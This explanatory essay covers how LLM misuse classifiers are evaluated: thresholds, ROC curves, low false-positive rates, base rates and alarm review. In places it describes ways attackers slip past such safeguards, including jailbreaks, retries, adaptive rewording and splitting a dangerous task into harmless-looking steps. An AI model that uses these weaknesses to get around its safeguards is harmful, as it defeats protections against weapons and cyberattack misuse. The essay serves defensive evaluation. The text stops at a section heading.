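# Why one operating point misstates the protection offered by misuse classifiers

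## What is a misuse classifier, and what is an operating point?

A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for dangerous content and blocks whatever scores above a set level. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) run these classifiers alongside the model, mainly to keep people from getting help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Such monitors are now standard for the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's Gemini models. Developers often summarize the protection in a single figure, such as the share of attacks the classifier blocked in a test. That figure depends on what the classifier scores, the score at which it starts blocking, and which examples the testers used.

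### Where the classifier sits

Developers use feedback from people or other AI systems to train models to refuse harmful requests. A model trained this way writes the refusal itself, as it would any other answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes this training as the first line of defence, but as not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Developers therefore add a classifier as a separate filter.

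A classifier's block and the model's own refusal are easy to confuse from outside. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for programmers who build on an Anthropic model, that both reach the programmer's software under the same "refusal" label. Only an extra field, which is sometimes empty, identifies the classifier that fired, so anyone who counts refusals without that field is measuring two safeguards at once. Testers can measure the model's own refusals separately by removing the classifiers that guard it in use. OpenAI's testers did this for the jailbreak tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests at release, so the refusal rates there reflect only the model's training.

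A classifier can score the request, the answer, or the two together. An input classifier scores the request before the model starts to answer, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic used to run one of each but has since replaced them with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic made this change because some answers look harmless alone but are harmful when read with the request. The paper's exchange classifier scores the request first and then the growing answer, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time, so it can block an answer before it starts or partway through. The checks on Anthropic's recent models cover stored memory, files and web search results as well as what the user typed, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched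 models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns users that such material can trigger a block.

Deployed systems often chain two classifiers to reduce computation. In the final version built by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, a linear probe, which is a very small classifier that uses numbers the model already computes while writing, scores every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is a weighted sum of the two (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the larger classifier). In a month's trial on live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. OpenAI similarly uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then a slower, specially trained model to match the answer to a list of threat categories and block high-risk answers.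 Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* points out that the early stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it only passes exchanges on for further checking. A flag rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage it describes, since the two rates in Anthropic's trial differed by a factor of about a hundred.

### What follows a block

When a classifier blocks a request, the simplest outcome is a refusal, in which the user gets a notice and no answer. Since the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has mostly preferred to rerun the blocked request on a less capable model, in the same conversation, and tell the user so. On Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Claude Opus 4.8, and those about biology and chemistry go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your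 conversation with Opus 5* lists attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning among the requests that the system blocks outright. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions and that a fallback answer was a far better experience than a refusal. This matters for the choice of threshold, because a developer can accept more false alarms when each one inconveniences the user less.

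A block can also count against the account. OpenAI sends accounts that reach certain risk levels to deeper automated review, and in some cases to human reviewers. The outcome may be extra monitoring, a stricter blocking configuration, loss of access to some capabilities, or a ban. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the model itself also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk.

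### From a score to four outcomes

A classifier's raw output is a score, say between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks any item that scores above it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) notes that most jailbreak detectors work this way. Each item is either harmful or harmless, and the system either blocks it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes. A harmful item is a true positive if the system blocks it and a false negative, or miss, if it gets through. A harmless item is a false positive if the system blocks it and a true negative if it gets through.

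"Positive" here means that the alarm went off. Usage varies, which matters when comparing figures. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, discusses a system that decides whether to restore people's access to their accounts, where a false positive is a hacker whom the system lets in.

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless requests, with the threshold at 0.8. All the counts in this example are invented.

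| Threshold 0.8 (illustration) | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Three rates follow:

- The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier blocks: 900 of 1,000, or 90%.
- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through: 100 of 1,000, or 10%. It always equals one minus the detection rate, and the letter q will stand for the miss rate on a single attempt.
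- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks: 500 of 100,000, or 0.5%.

The operating point is the pair of error rates that one threshold produces on one set of test data. Here it is a miss rate of 10% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The miss rate is a share of harmful requests and the false-positive rate is a share of harmless ones, so neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

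Now the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5 and runs the same requests through the same classifier.

| Threshold 0.5 (illustration) | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The detection rate is now 99%, the miss rate 1% and the false-positive rate 5%. The classifier has learned nothing in between. It catches 90 more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, fifty for each extra catch. The developer could truthfully advertise "90% blocked" or "99% blocked" for one and the same piece of software, and a reader who saw only that number would have no idea what it had cost. (A graph of the detection rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds is a ROC curve.)

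Some real tests report both the share of harmful requests stopped and the share of harmless ones stopped by mistake. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards on, counting blocks and the model's own refusals together. In the results OpenAI published, GPT-6 Astra turned down 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and 4.7% of the harmless ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol turned down 66.2% and 1%, respectively. A reader who saw only the first figure for each model would see an improvement and miss the rise in harmless requests turned down.

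The choice of operating point depends on which error does more harm. Gmail users mind losing a real message more than deleting occasional spam, so Google set its filter, according to Bursztein, to put only 0.05% of good mail in the spam folder while letting 0.1% of spam into the inbox. For misuse classifiers that cover dangerous capabilities, missing a harmful request is the worse error, so developers accept blocking more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company blocks to catch more harmful ones, even though it knows that requests in the band are probably harmless. The company made this band wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

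The measured false-positive rate also depends on which requests the tester labels harmless. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, where "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. It blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests as part of the margin, though it does not consider that category highly concerning. A tester who labels those requests harmless will report a higher false-positive rate for the same classifier than one who leaves them out of the test.

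### Choosing the threshold, and the data behind it

A common way to choose an operating point is to set a limit on false alarms and accept whatever detection rate results. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. On Anthropic's own traffic, the same classifier refused 0.038%, evidently because the people writing to Claude differed somewhat from those in WildChat.

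In that case the gap favoured users. Tehabsim and colleagues found a much larger one in the other direction. They took MTK, a research detector that works from a model's internal signals, and set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 5% on a curated collection of instructions. When they ran it on harmless prompts from real users, with Llama-2 as the guarded model, the false-positive rate was 23.6% on one collection and 20.0% on another. Across the four models they tried, the rate on the first collection ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. These are academic detectors on fairly small, older models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a commercial system. But any threshold gives its intended error rate only while the traffic resembles the data used to set it. Even small increases in that rate matter at high volume. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), an email filter with a false-positive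 rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts, and at 1.5% it sends 750.

*AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of attacks on AI agents connected to business software, instead uses the threshold with the best F1 on a separate part of the data. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of blocked items that are in fact harmful. The threshold then stays fixed for the test itself. This matters because testers who pick a threshold after seeing the results can choose the one that makes their classifier look best on that particular set, and a defender in the field never gets that chance.

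The harmful examples in a test set need the same scrutiny. OpenAI evaluates its misuse monitor on deliberately difficult material: borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators found, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the miss rate on such material may be higher or lower than the miss rate on what attackers actually send.

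Besides moving the threshold, developers can change the classifier itself. Retraining can in principle lower both error rates, whereas lowering the threshold reduces misses only by adding false alarms. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier for Fable 5 should catch, and retrained the classifier on new data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing. The announcement is less exact about misses, saying that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

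A product can also have more than one operating point at a time. OpenAI applies stricter configurations to suspect accounts, and both companies offer looser ones to vetted researchers, so two people can send the same words to the same model and face different thresholds.

### Jailbreaks and the people who look for them

In practice, some harmful requests come from people trying to get past the filter. The table doesn't account for this because it treats the requests as fixed.

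A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. Cunningham and colleagues count a strategy as universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a given field.

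Red-teaming means testing a safeguard by having people or programs attack it with permission. Developers hire specialist firms to do this, offer bounties to outsiders, and increasingly use other AI models.

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to how the safeguard behaves. OpenAI tests its models with a fixed list of attack prompts and also with automated adaptive attackers, which adjust their strategy over several turns based on the model's answers.

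Most headline figures come from something closer to the list. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that a new classifier blocked a newly reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that covered only that technique. A claim of "99% blocked" describes one threshold, one test set and one attempt per item. How well does it measure protection against an attacker, who chooses both the input and the number of attempts?

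## What does a ROC curve show that a single error rate hides?

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a classifier's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. Each point on the curve is one operating point, so the curve includes every "X% blocked" claim the developer could truthfully make from that test.

### Building the curve

Suppose a classifier has scored nine requests, four harmful and five harmless. The table lists them from highest score to lowest, along with the two rates that result from setting the threshold just below each score.

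| Score (illustration) | Request | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | harmful | 25% | 0% |
| 0.91 | harmful | 50% | 0% |
| 0.84 | harmless | 50% | 20% |
| 0.77 | harmful | 75% | 20% |
| 0.62 | harmless | 75% | 40% |
| 0.55 | harmful | 100% | 40% |
| 0.40 | harmless | 100% | 60% |
| 0.22 | harmless | 100% | 80% |
| 0.08 | harmless | 100% | 100% |

With the threshold above 0.96, the classifier blocks nothing, so both rates are zero and the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, each harmful request the classifier blocks adds a quarter to the detection rate and moves the curve up, and each harmless one adds a fifth to the false-positive rate and moves it right. In the last row the classifier blocks everything, and the curve ends in the top right corner. A perfect classifier would score all four harmful requests above every harmless one,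 so its curve would run straight up the left edge and then along the top. If a classifier scored requests at random, its curve would stay near the diagonal.

The true positive and false positive rates don't depend on the base rate, so the same curve describes traffic in which one request in ten is harmful and traffic in which one in a million is. The graph also leaves out the threshold values, so a developer can have an excellent curve and still not know which point on it the product will operate at. The curve depends only on the order of the scores. If scores run from 0 to 1, halving them all would leave the curve unchanged, but a threshold of 0.8 would then block nothing.

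Some classifiers return a verdict without a score, so they have no ROC curve. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tried four wordings of a question asking Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, whether prompts were attacks. The attacks were instructions hidden in emails and other outside material. One wording caught 11% of them with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, and another caught 93% with a rate of 18.9%. Each wording gives a separate operating point, and the user can't adjust a threshold to get points in between.

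### Two classifiers that meet at one point

In an invented example, two classifiers, A and B, each catch 95% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1%. They guard a product that receives 10 million harmless requests a day.

| False-positive rate (illustration) | Harmless requests blocked per day | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 97% | 99% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 95% | 95% |
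| 0.1% | 10,000 | 88% | 40% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 85% | 20% |

Both developers can advertise 95% detection at 1% false positives. If 100,000 wrongful blocks a day is too many and the product has to run at a 0.05% false-positive rate, A's classifier misses 15% of harmful requests and B's misses 80%. A mass-market product may well have to run at that rate. Anthropic's two-stage system refuses 0.05% of live traffic, so its false-positive rate is about that or lower.

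B could have such a curve if a small slice of harmless traffic, perhaps questions from virology students, scored higher than most attacks. Any threshold high enough to let the students' questions through would also let through most of the attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier already flags the students' questions, so a measurement at that point alone doesn't reveal the problem.

Fomin's main classifier, a linear probe on the same Llama model, shows a real drop of this kind, from 55.6% of jailbreaks caught at a false-positive rate of 3% to 20.4% at 0.4%. Fomin compared it with two Meta filters, at each filter's own false-positive rate. The probe caught nearly twice as many jailbreaks as Llama Guard (28.9%) at 3%, but fewer than half as many as Prompt Guard 2 (48.5%) at 0.4%. Whether the probe is a good jailbreak detector therefore depends on how many false alarms are acceptable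 in the product.

### Why the area under the curve is a poor summary

Researchers often summarize a ROC curve by the area under it (AUC or AUROC). This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The list of nine requests gives 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the area is 0.85. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and a random one has an area of about 0.5.

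But the area averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and nobody would deploy a filter that blocks half of its harmless traffic. Joining the points of the invented example with straight lines gives A an area of 0.983 and B an area of 0.990. By this measure B is the better classifier, although at a false-positive rate of 0.05% it catches less than a quarter of what A catches. False-positive rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the graph's width, so even a classifier that detects nothing there loses at most 0.001 of area.

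Privacy researchers ran into this problem with membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Here the attacker runs the classifier, and a false positive is a wrong guess that a record was in the data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) examined a simple attack that was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of records it was most confident were members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members.

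Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the detection rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, which was already common practice elsewhere in computer security. They also asked researchers to publish the whole curve on logarithmic axes. On a logarithmic horizontal axis, each tenfold drop in the false-positive rate gets the same width, so the range from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%, and the gap between A and B would be easy to see. A third option is to report the partial area, which is the area under the curve up to a chosen false-positive rate. Up to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the average detection rate is about 65% for A and 20% for B. The convention has lasted in privacy research. For example, *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, uses the detection rate at low false-positive rates and the partial area as its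 main measures and gives the full area only for comparison with older work.

The lesson also applies to misuse classifiers, but their detection rate at the low false-positive rate has to be high, not just better than chance. A privacy attack succeeds if it is reliably right about a handful of people, but a safeguard that catches only a handful of attacks has failed.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found that the area under the ROC curve can even lead to the wrong decision. They studied safety routers, which choose the model that answers a request but don't block requests themselves. In a simulation, they held the area at 0.80 and varied only the spread of scores among harmful cases relative to harmless ones. At one extreme, the router produced about 1 percentage point less harm than the best single model, and at the other, about 5.5 points more.

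### Comparing products by one point each

Buyers of misuse classifiers seldom get ROC curves, and independent testers may not either. The BELLS benchmark, led by the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, compares products at one operating point each. In early 2025, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn tested five specialised filters and six general-purpose models for *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025). They simply asked the general-purpose models to label each prompt harmful or benign. The test used 990 plain prompts, split equally among benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. Detection rates on jailbreaks and on plainly worded harmful prompts each make up a quarter of the BELLS score, and the share of benign prompts that the filter does not flag makes up half.

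GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926, and Nvidia's NeMo was the best specialised product, at 0.820. A filter that never blocked anything would score 0.5. LLM Guard's score of 0.700 combines very different detection rates. It caught about 80% of the jailbreaks but only 0.2% of the harmful questions asked without a jailbreak, and it flagged no benign prompts. (The paper's summary table swaps the headings of the two detection columns, as its breakdown by type of harm shows.)

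A single operating point can't distinguish a poor classifier from a decent one with a very high threshold. LLM Guard may be unable to recognise a plain harmful question, since its makers built it to spot jailbreaks, or its threshold may be too high. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post about the results, acknowledges that some vendors may tune their products to avoid false alarms even though they then miss more misuse, and calls this part of the problem. A ROC curve would show whether the classifier ranks requests well enough for the vendor to lower the threshold and gain many detections with few false alarms, or so badly that no threshold would help.

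The benchmark's successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including one product at two settings. This time the best specialised filters matched the best general-purpose models at spotting plainly worded harmful requests. The leader, Qwen3Guard, can label a prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. It caught 94.9% of harmful requests when "controversial" counted as harmful and 82.3% when it didn't. The stricter setting caught 12.6 points more without flagging any of the 300 benign prompts, probably because the test set contained only clearly harmful or clearly benign prompts. A stricter setting would produce most of its false positives on borderline prompts, which the team excluded.

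### How many test items a low rate needs

A rate of zero in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a classifier's true miss rate is q and the test items are independent, the chance that it blocks all n harmful items is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

With no misses in 300 trials, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. The same calculation works for false positives. Mariaccia and colleagues give LLM Guard's false-positive rate as "0.0% ± 0.0%", but they measured it on 330 benign prompts, so the true rate could be 0.9%. At that rate, the invented product with 10 million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 90,000 of them. Waibl and colleagues handle this better by reporting no false alarms on 300 prompts as a range from 0 to 1.3%, which is slightly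 wider than the 3/n rule gives because their interval is two-sided.

A test with 300 harmless prompts cannot measure the region where A and B differ, because one false alarm is already a rate of 0.33% and the curve has no points between that and zero. Showing that a false-positive rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless requests without a single false alarm. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within a fifth either way takes about 100 false alarms, and therefore some 200,000 harmless requests. The detection rate at 0.05% is also uncertain with only 6,000 harmless requests, because the threshold depends on the three or four that score highest, and one unusual request among them can shift it considerably.

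These calculations assume that the test items are independent. Jailbreak test sets often violate this assumption because they wrap a few harmful requests in many different jailbreaks. One set in BELLS-O has 8,233 harmful prompts made from ten requests. GPT-5.2, used as a filter, caught 94.8% of them. Treating the prompts as independent would give a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Waibl and colleagues accounted for the shared requests and got a range from 90.1% to 99.6%. A large prompt count is therefore hard to interpret without the number of distinct requests.

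### A curve belongs to its test data

A larger test set narrows the margin of error, but it doesn't help if real traffic differs from the test items. Fomin measured this effect in detectors of malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them attacks. Researchers usually test on a randomly held-out part of each dataset. Tested this way, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin trained the probe on 17 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset in turn. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

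A likely reason for the gap is that many collections contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly by recognising the collection. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. Still, removing the giveaway features Fomin identified barely changed the results, and Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies failed to close it.

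Even with an area under the curve of 0.912, the probe's error rates at a fixed threshold varied widely between collections. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, and 17.4% of the messages in the Enron email archive. It caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench, both standard collections. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the collection. Fomin's results come from simple probes on small open models, and a company that retrains on its own traffic should do better, at least until that traffic changes.

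Bhatti and Vaddina saw a larger drop in their routers' predictions of which requests would draw harmful answers. The area under the curve was 0.856 when they split the requests at random and 0.651 when the test requests came from categories of harm absent from training. They fairly note that if a product's future requests come from the same categories as its past ones, knowing the categories is legitimate information and the higher figure is the relevant one. That condition may be roughly true for ordinary users, but people looking for a way past a filter have every reason to try requests unlike those in its training data.

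A single product at its default settings can have very different false-positive rates on different tests. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, flagged 20.3% of the ordinary benign prompts in BELLS-O. On the jailbreak sets, it had the highest detection rate of any system, 95.3%, and a false-positive rate of 81.9%. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% on the same sets with a false-positive rate of 15.9%. The benign items in these sets include harmless questions inside jailbreak wrappers, which BELLS-O labels benign because nothing in them is dangerous. A company that wants to stop every jailbreak attempt, whatever the question inside, would count many of those false positives as correct blocks.

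Labels can be uncertain even when everyone agrees on the policy. Bhatti and Vaddina used two published automated judges to decide whether a model's answer was harmful, and the judges' labels matched in 82.8% of cases. A classifier that predicted one judge's labels perfectly would have an area under the ROC curve of only 0.746 when scored against the other's.

The origin of the test prompts can also favour one system. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model easily ranked first, catching about 97% of harmful requests, but another Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After the researchers had those prompts reworded, the top model's detection rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' rates changed little.

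### Retries, adaptation and chains

Even a full curve, plotted on a logarithmic axis from hundreds of thousands of items that resemble live traffic, counts each item only once. An attacker whose request is blocked can reword it and try again, and the chance of eventual success depends on whether the classifier's misses are spread evenly across requests or concentrated on a few. Two classifiers with identical curves can differ completely in this respect.

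The curve is also measured on a fixed set of harmful items. An adaptive attacker looks for new wordings that the classifier scores low, and the curve doesn't show how far the detection rate will fall as a result. Fomin warns that a detector that performs well on unfamiliar datasets may still fail against attacks designed to evade it. BELLS-O leaves out multi-turn conversations and attacks optimised by a program against a particular model.

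Finally, a ROC curve is computed from single requests or exchanges, but the harm may come from a series of them. If an attacker splits a dangerous task into steps that are each harmless on their own, a tester would label every step harmless. The classifier could then let the entire task through without any step counting as a miss.

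## How does the rarity of misuse change what the error rates mean?

The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that a classifier blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. A reviewer looking at a blocked request doesn't yet know whether it is harmful. The probability that it is harmful is the classifier's precision, which depends on the base rate of misuse. When misuse is rare, precision can be very low even if both rates look excellent.

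### What an alarm means

Call the base rate π, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. Among N exchanges, πN are harmful, and the classifier blocks dπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it blocks f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the number of harmful blocked items divided by the number of all blocked items, and N cancels:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alarm given misuse into the probability of misuse given an alarm.

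Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million exchanges a day and one in a million is harmful. Its classifier has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It blocks 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges, along with about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 blocked exchanges is harmful. The table repeats the calculation with other invented rates, keeping detection at 99%.

| Base rate (illustration) | False-positive rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
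|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 990 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 99 | 5,000,000 | 0.002% |
| 8 in 100 | 0.05% | 7,920,000 | 46,000 | 99.4% |

The detection rate affects precision much less than the false-positive rate does. If the classifier in the first row caught only half of the harmful exchanges, its precision would still be 0.1%. When misuse is this rare, precision is roughly πd/f. Raising d from 50% to 100% at most doubles precision, whereas f can differ between classifiers by a factor of a hundred or more.

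An alarm raises the chance that an exchange was harmful from one in a million to about one in 500, so a precision of 0.2% doesn't make the classifier a bad one. The alarm multiplies the odds of harm by d/f, or 1,980. For half of the alarms to be right, that factor would have to be about a million, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0001%. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about three million harmless requests without a false alarm to show a rate that low.

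### Intrusion detection had the problem first

The argument comes from research on intrusion detection systems, which search computer logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied Bayes' theorem to their alarms. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. The paper's introductory example is a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

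Axelsson then imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms point to a real break-in. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system more than missed attacks do. In published tests, some detectors came close to the required false-positive rate, while others had rates ten to a thousand times higher.

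The argument was weaker on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggested that most people would lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false.

Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, looked for a way to build the base rate into the evaluation. Axelsson had wanted two probabilities to be high: that an alarm means an attack, and that no alarm means no attack. Cárdenas and colleagues pointed out that the second is always close to one when attacks are rare. In the chatbot illustration, 99.9999% of exchanges would be harmless even if the classifier never blocked anything. The first probability, precision, is also insufficient on its own, because a detector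 can reach very high precision by almost never raising an alarm and missing nearly every attack.

They therefore proposed the intrusion detector operating characteristic (IDOC), a graph of detection rate against precision with a separate curve for each plausible base rate. One detector in their paper caught 67% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.028%, which is a single point on a ROC curve. Its precision is 96% if one event in 100 is an attack, 14% at the test data's own base rate of 6.5 in 100,000, and 0.2% at one in a million, so on the IDOC graph it becomes several points at the same height. *Evaluation of Classifiers* (Cárdenas and Baras, 2006) describes a variant, the B-ROC curve, which has the share of alarms that are false on the horizontal axis, so good detectors sit in the top left corner as they do on a ROC curve.

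Cárdenas and Baras also asked designers to state the expected likelihood of an attack and the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one item. The unit matters because a false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange is almost the same as one of 5% per session if each session has 100 exchanges and false alarms occur at random.

Twenty years later, most testers still leave out the base rate. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that misbehave, for instance because an outsider planted instructions in an email the agent reads. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues built had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, caught 77% of attacks and had a false-positive rate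 of 19%. On their test set, where about half of the sessions were attacks, those rates imply a precision of about 80%. At an attack rate of 2%, precision was 7.6%, or twelve false alarms for every true one, and at 0.1% it was 0.4%. A second detector caught fewer attacks (68%) but had a false-positive rate of 4.5%, and at the 2% attack rate its precision was three times as high.

### The false-positive budget

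The other measure that Cárdenas and colleagues examined is expected cost. If a miss costs M, a false alarm costs A and correct decisions cost nothing, the average cost per exchange is

πqM + (1 − π)fA,

where q is the miss rate. Lowering the threshold pays off only as long as the number of extra false alarms per extra catch stays below M/A.

Rarity makes this condition much harder to meet. In the invented example that introduced thresholds, about one request in a hundred in the test set was harmful, and lowering the threshold added fifty false alarms per extra catch. If one request in a million is harmful, the same change would add 500,000 false alarms per extra catch. That might still be worthwhile if a false alarm only means the user gets an answer from a weaker model and a miss could help someone build a biological weapon.

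M is very hard to estimate for harms of that kind, so developers tend to work to a fixed limit on false alarms, the false-positive budget. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier paper from Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds for an input and an output classifier. They chose the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within fixed limits on three sets of prompts, such as a false-positive rate of at most 5% on single-turn requests from WildChat. These limits therefore constrained how low the miss rate could go. The team had put robustness first in an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate no product could sustain.

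Reviewers' time limits how many alarms a classifier can usefully raise, often more tightly than users' patience does. If a reviewer can read 200 alarms a day (again an illustration), the 50,000 daily alarms in the table's first row need 250 reviewers, who together would find 99 real cases. A company with 25 reviewers would have to either leave some alarms unread or raise the threshold until the false-positive rate was about 0.005%, which would miss more real cases. Bursztein recommends human review when the stakes are high and the classifier is unsure, and an appeals process to correct the remaining mistakes.

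If reviewers can handle only a fixed number of alarms, the tolerable false-positive rate also falls as a product grows. When harmless traffic doubles, that rate halves, and the same classifier has to run at a higher threshold. Axelsson expected a similar problem in intrusion detection, because computer logs were likely to grow faster than the number of intrusions. In the cost analysis by Cárdenas and colleagues, the best operating point moves down the ROC curve as attacks become rarer or false alarms more expensive. Eventually the best point is the corner where the detector never raises an alarm, and the operator would do better to switch it off or buy a better one.

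### What an alarm can justify

Low precision does little damage if an alarm only blocks the exchange. A harmless exchange in the first row has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrongly blocked, and the user can usually rephrase the question. Low precision matters far more if an alarm triggers a punishment. Suppose the company banned an account after a single alarm, and each alarm came from a different account. It would ban 99 misusers and 50,000 innocent users a day, so 99.8% of the bans would be mistakes. If false alarms fell evenly on everyone, an innocent person with ten exchanges a day would have an 84% chance of being banned within a year. The risk would probably be higher for students and professionals in sensitive fields, since Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised the false-positive rate more noticeably on chemistry questions.

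Ignoring the alarms isn't sensible either, especially since bans can slow an attacker who keeps retrying. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring signals makes the system useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. A developer using a misuse classifier can investigate an account after one alarm and ban it only on stronger evidence, such as repeated alarms or a reviewer's confirmation.

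### How common is misuse?

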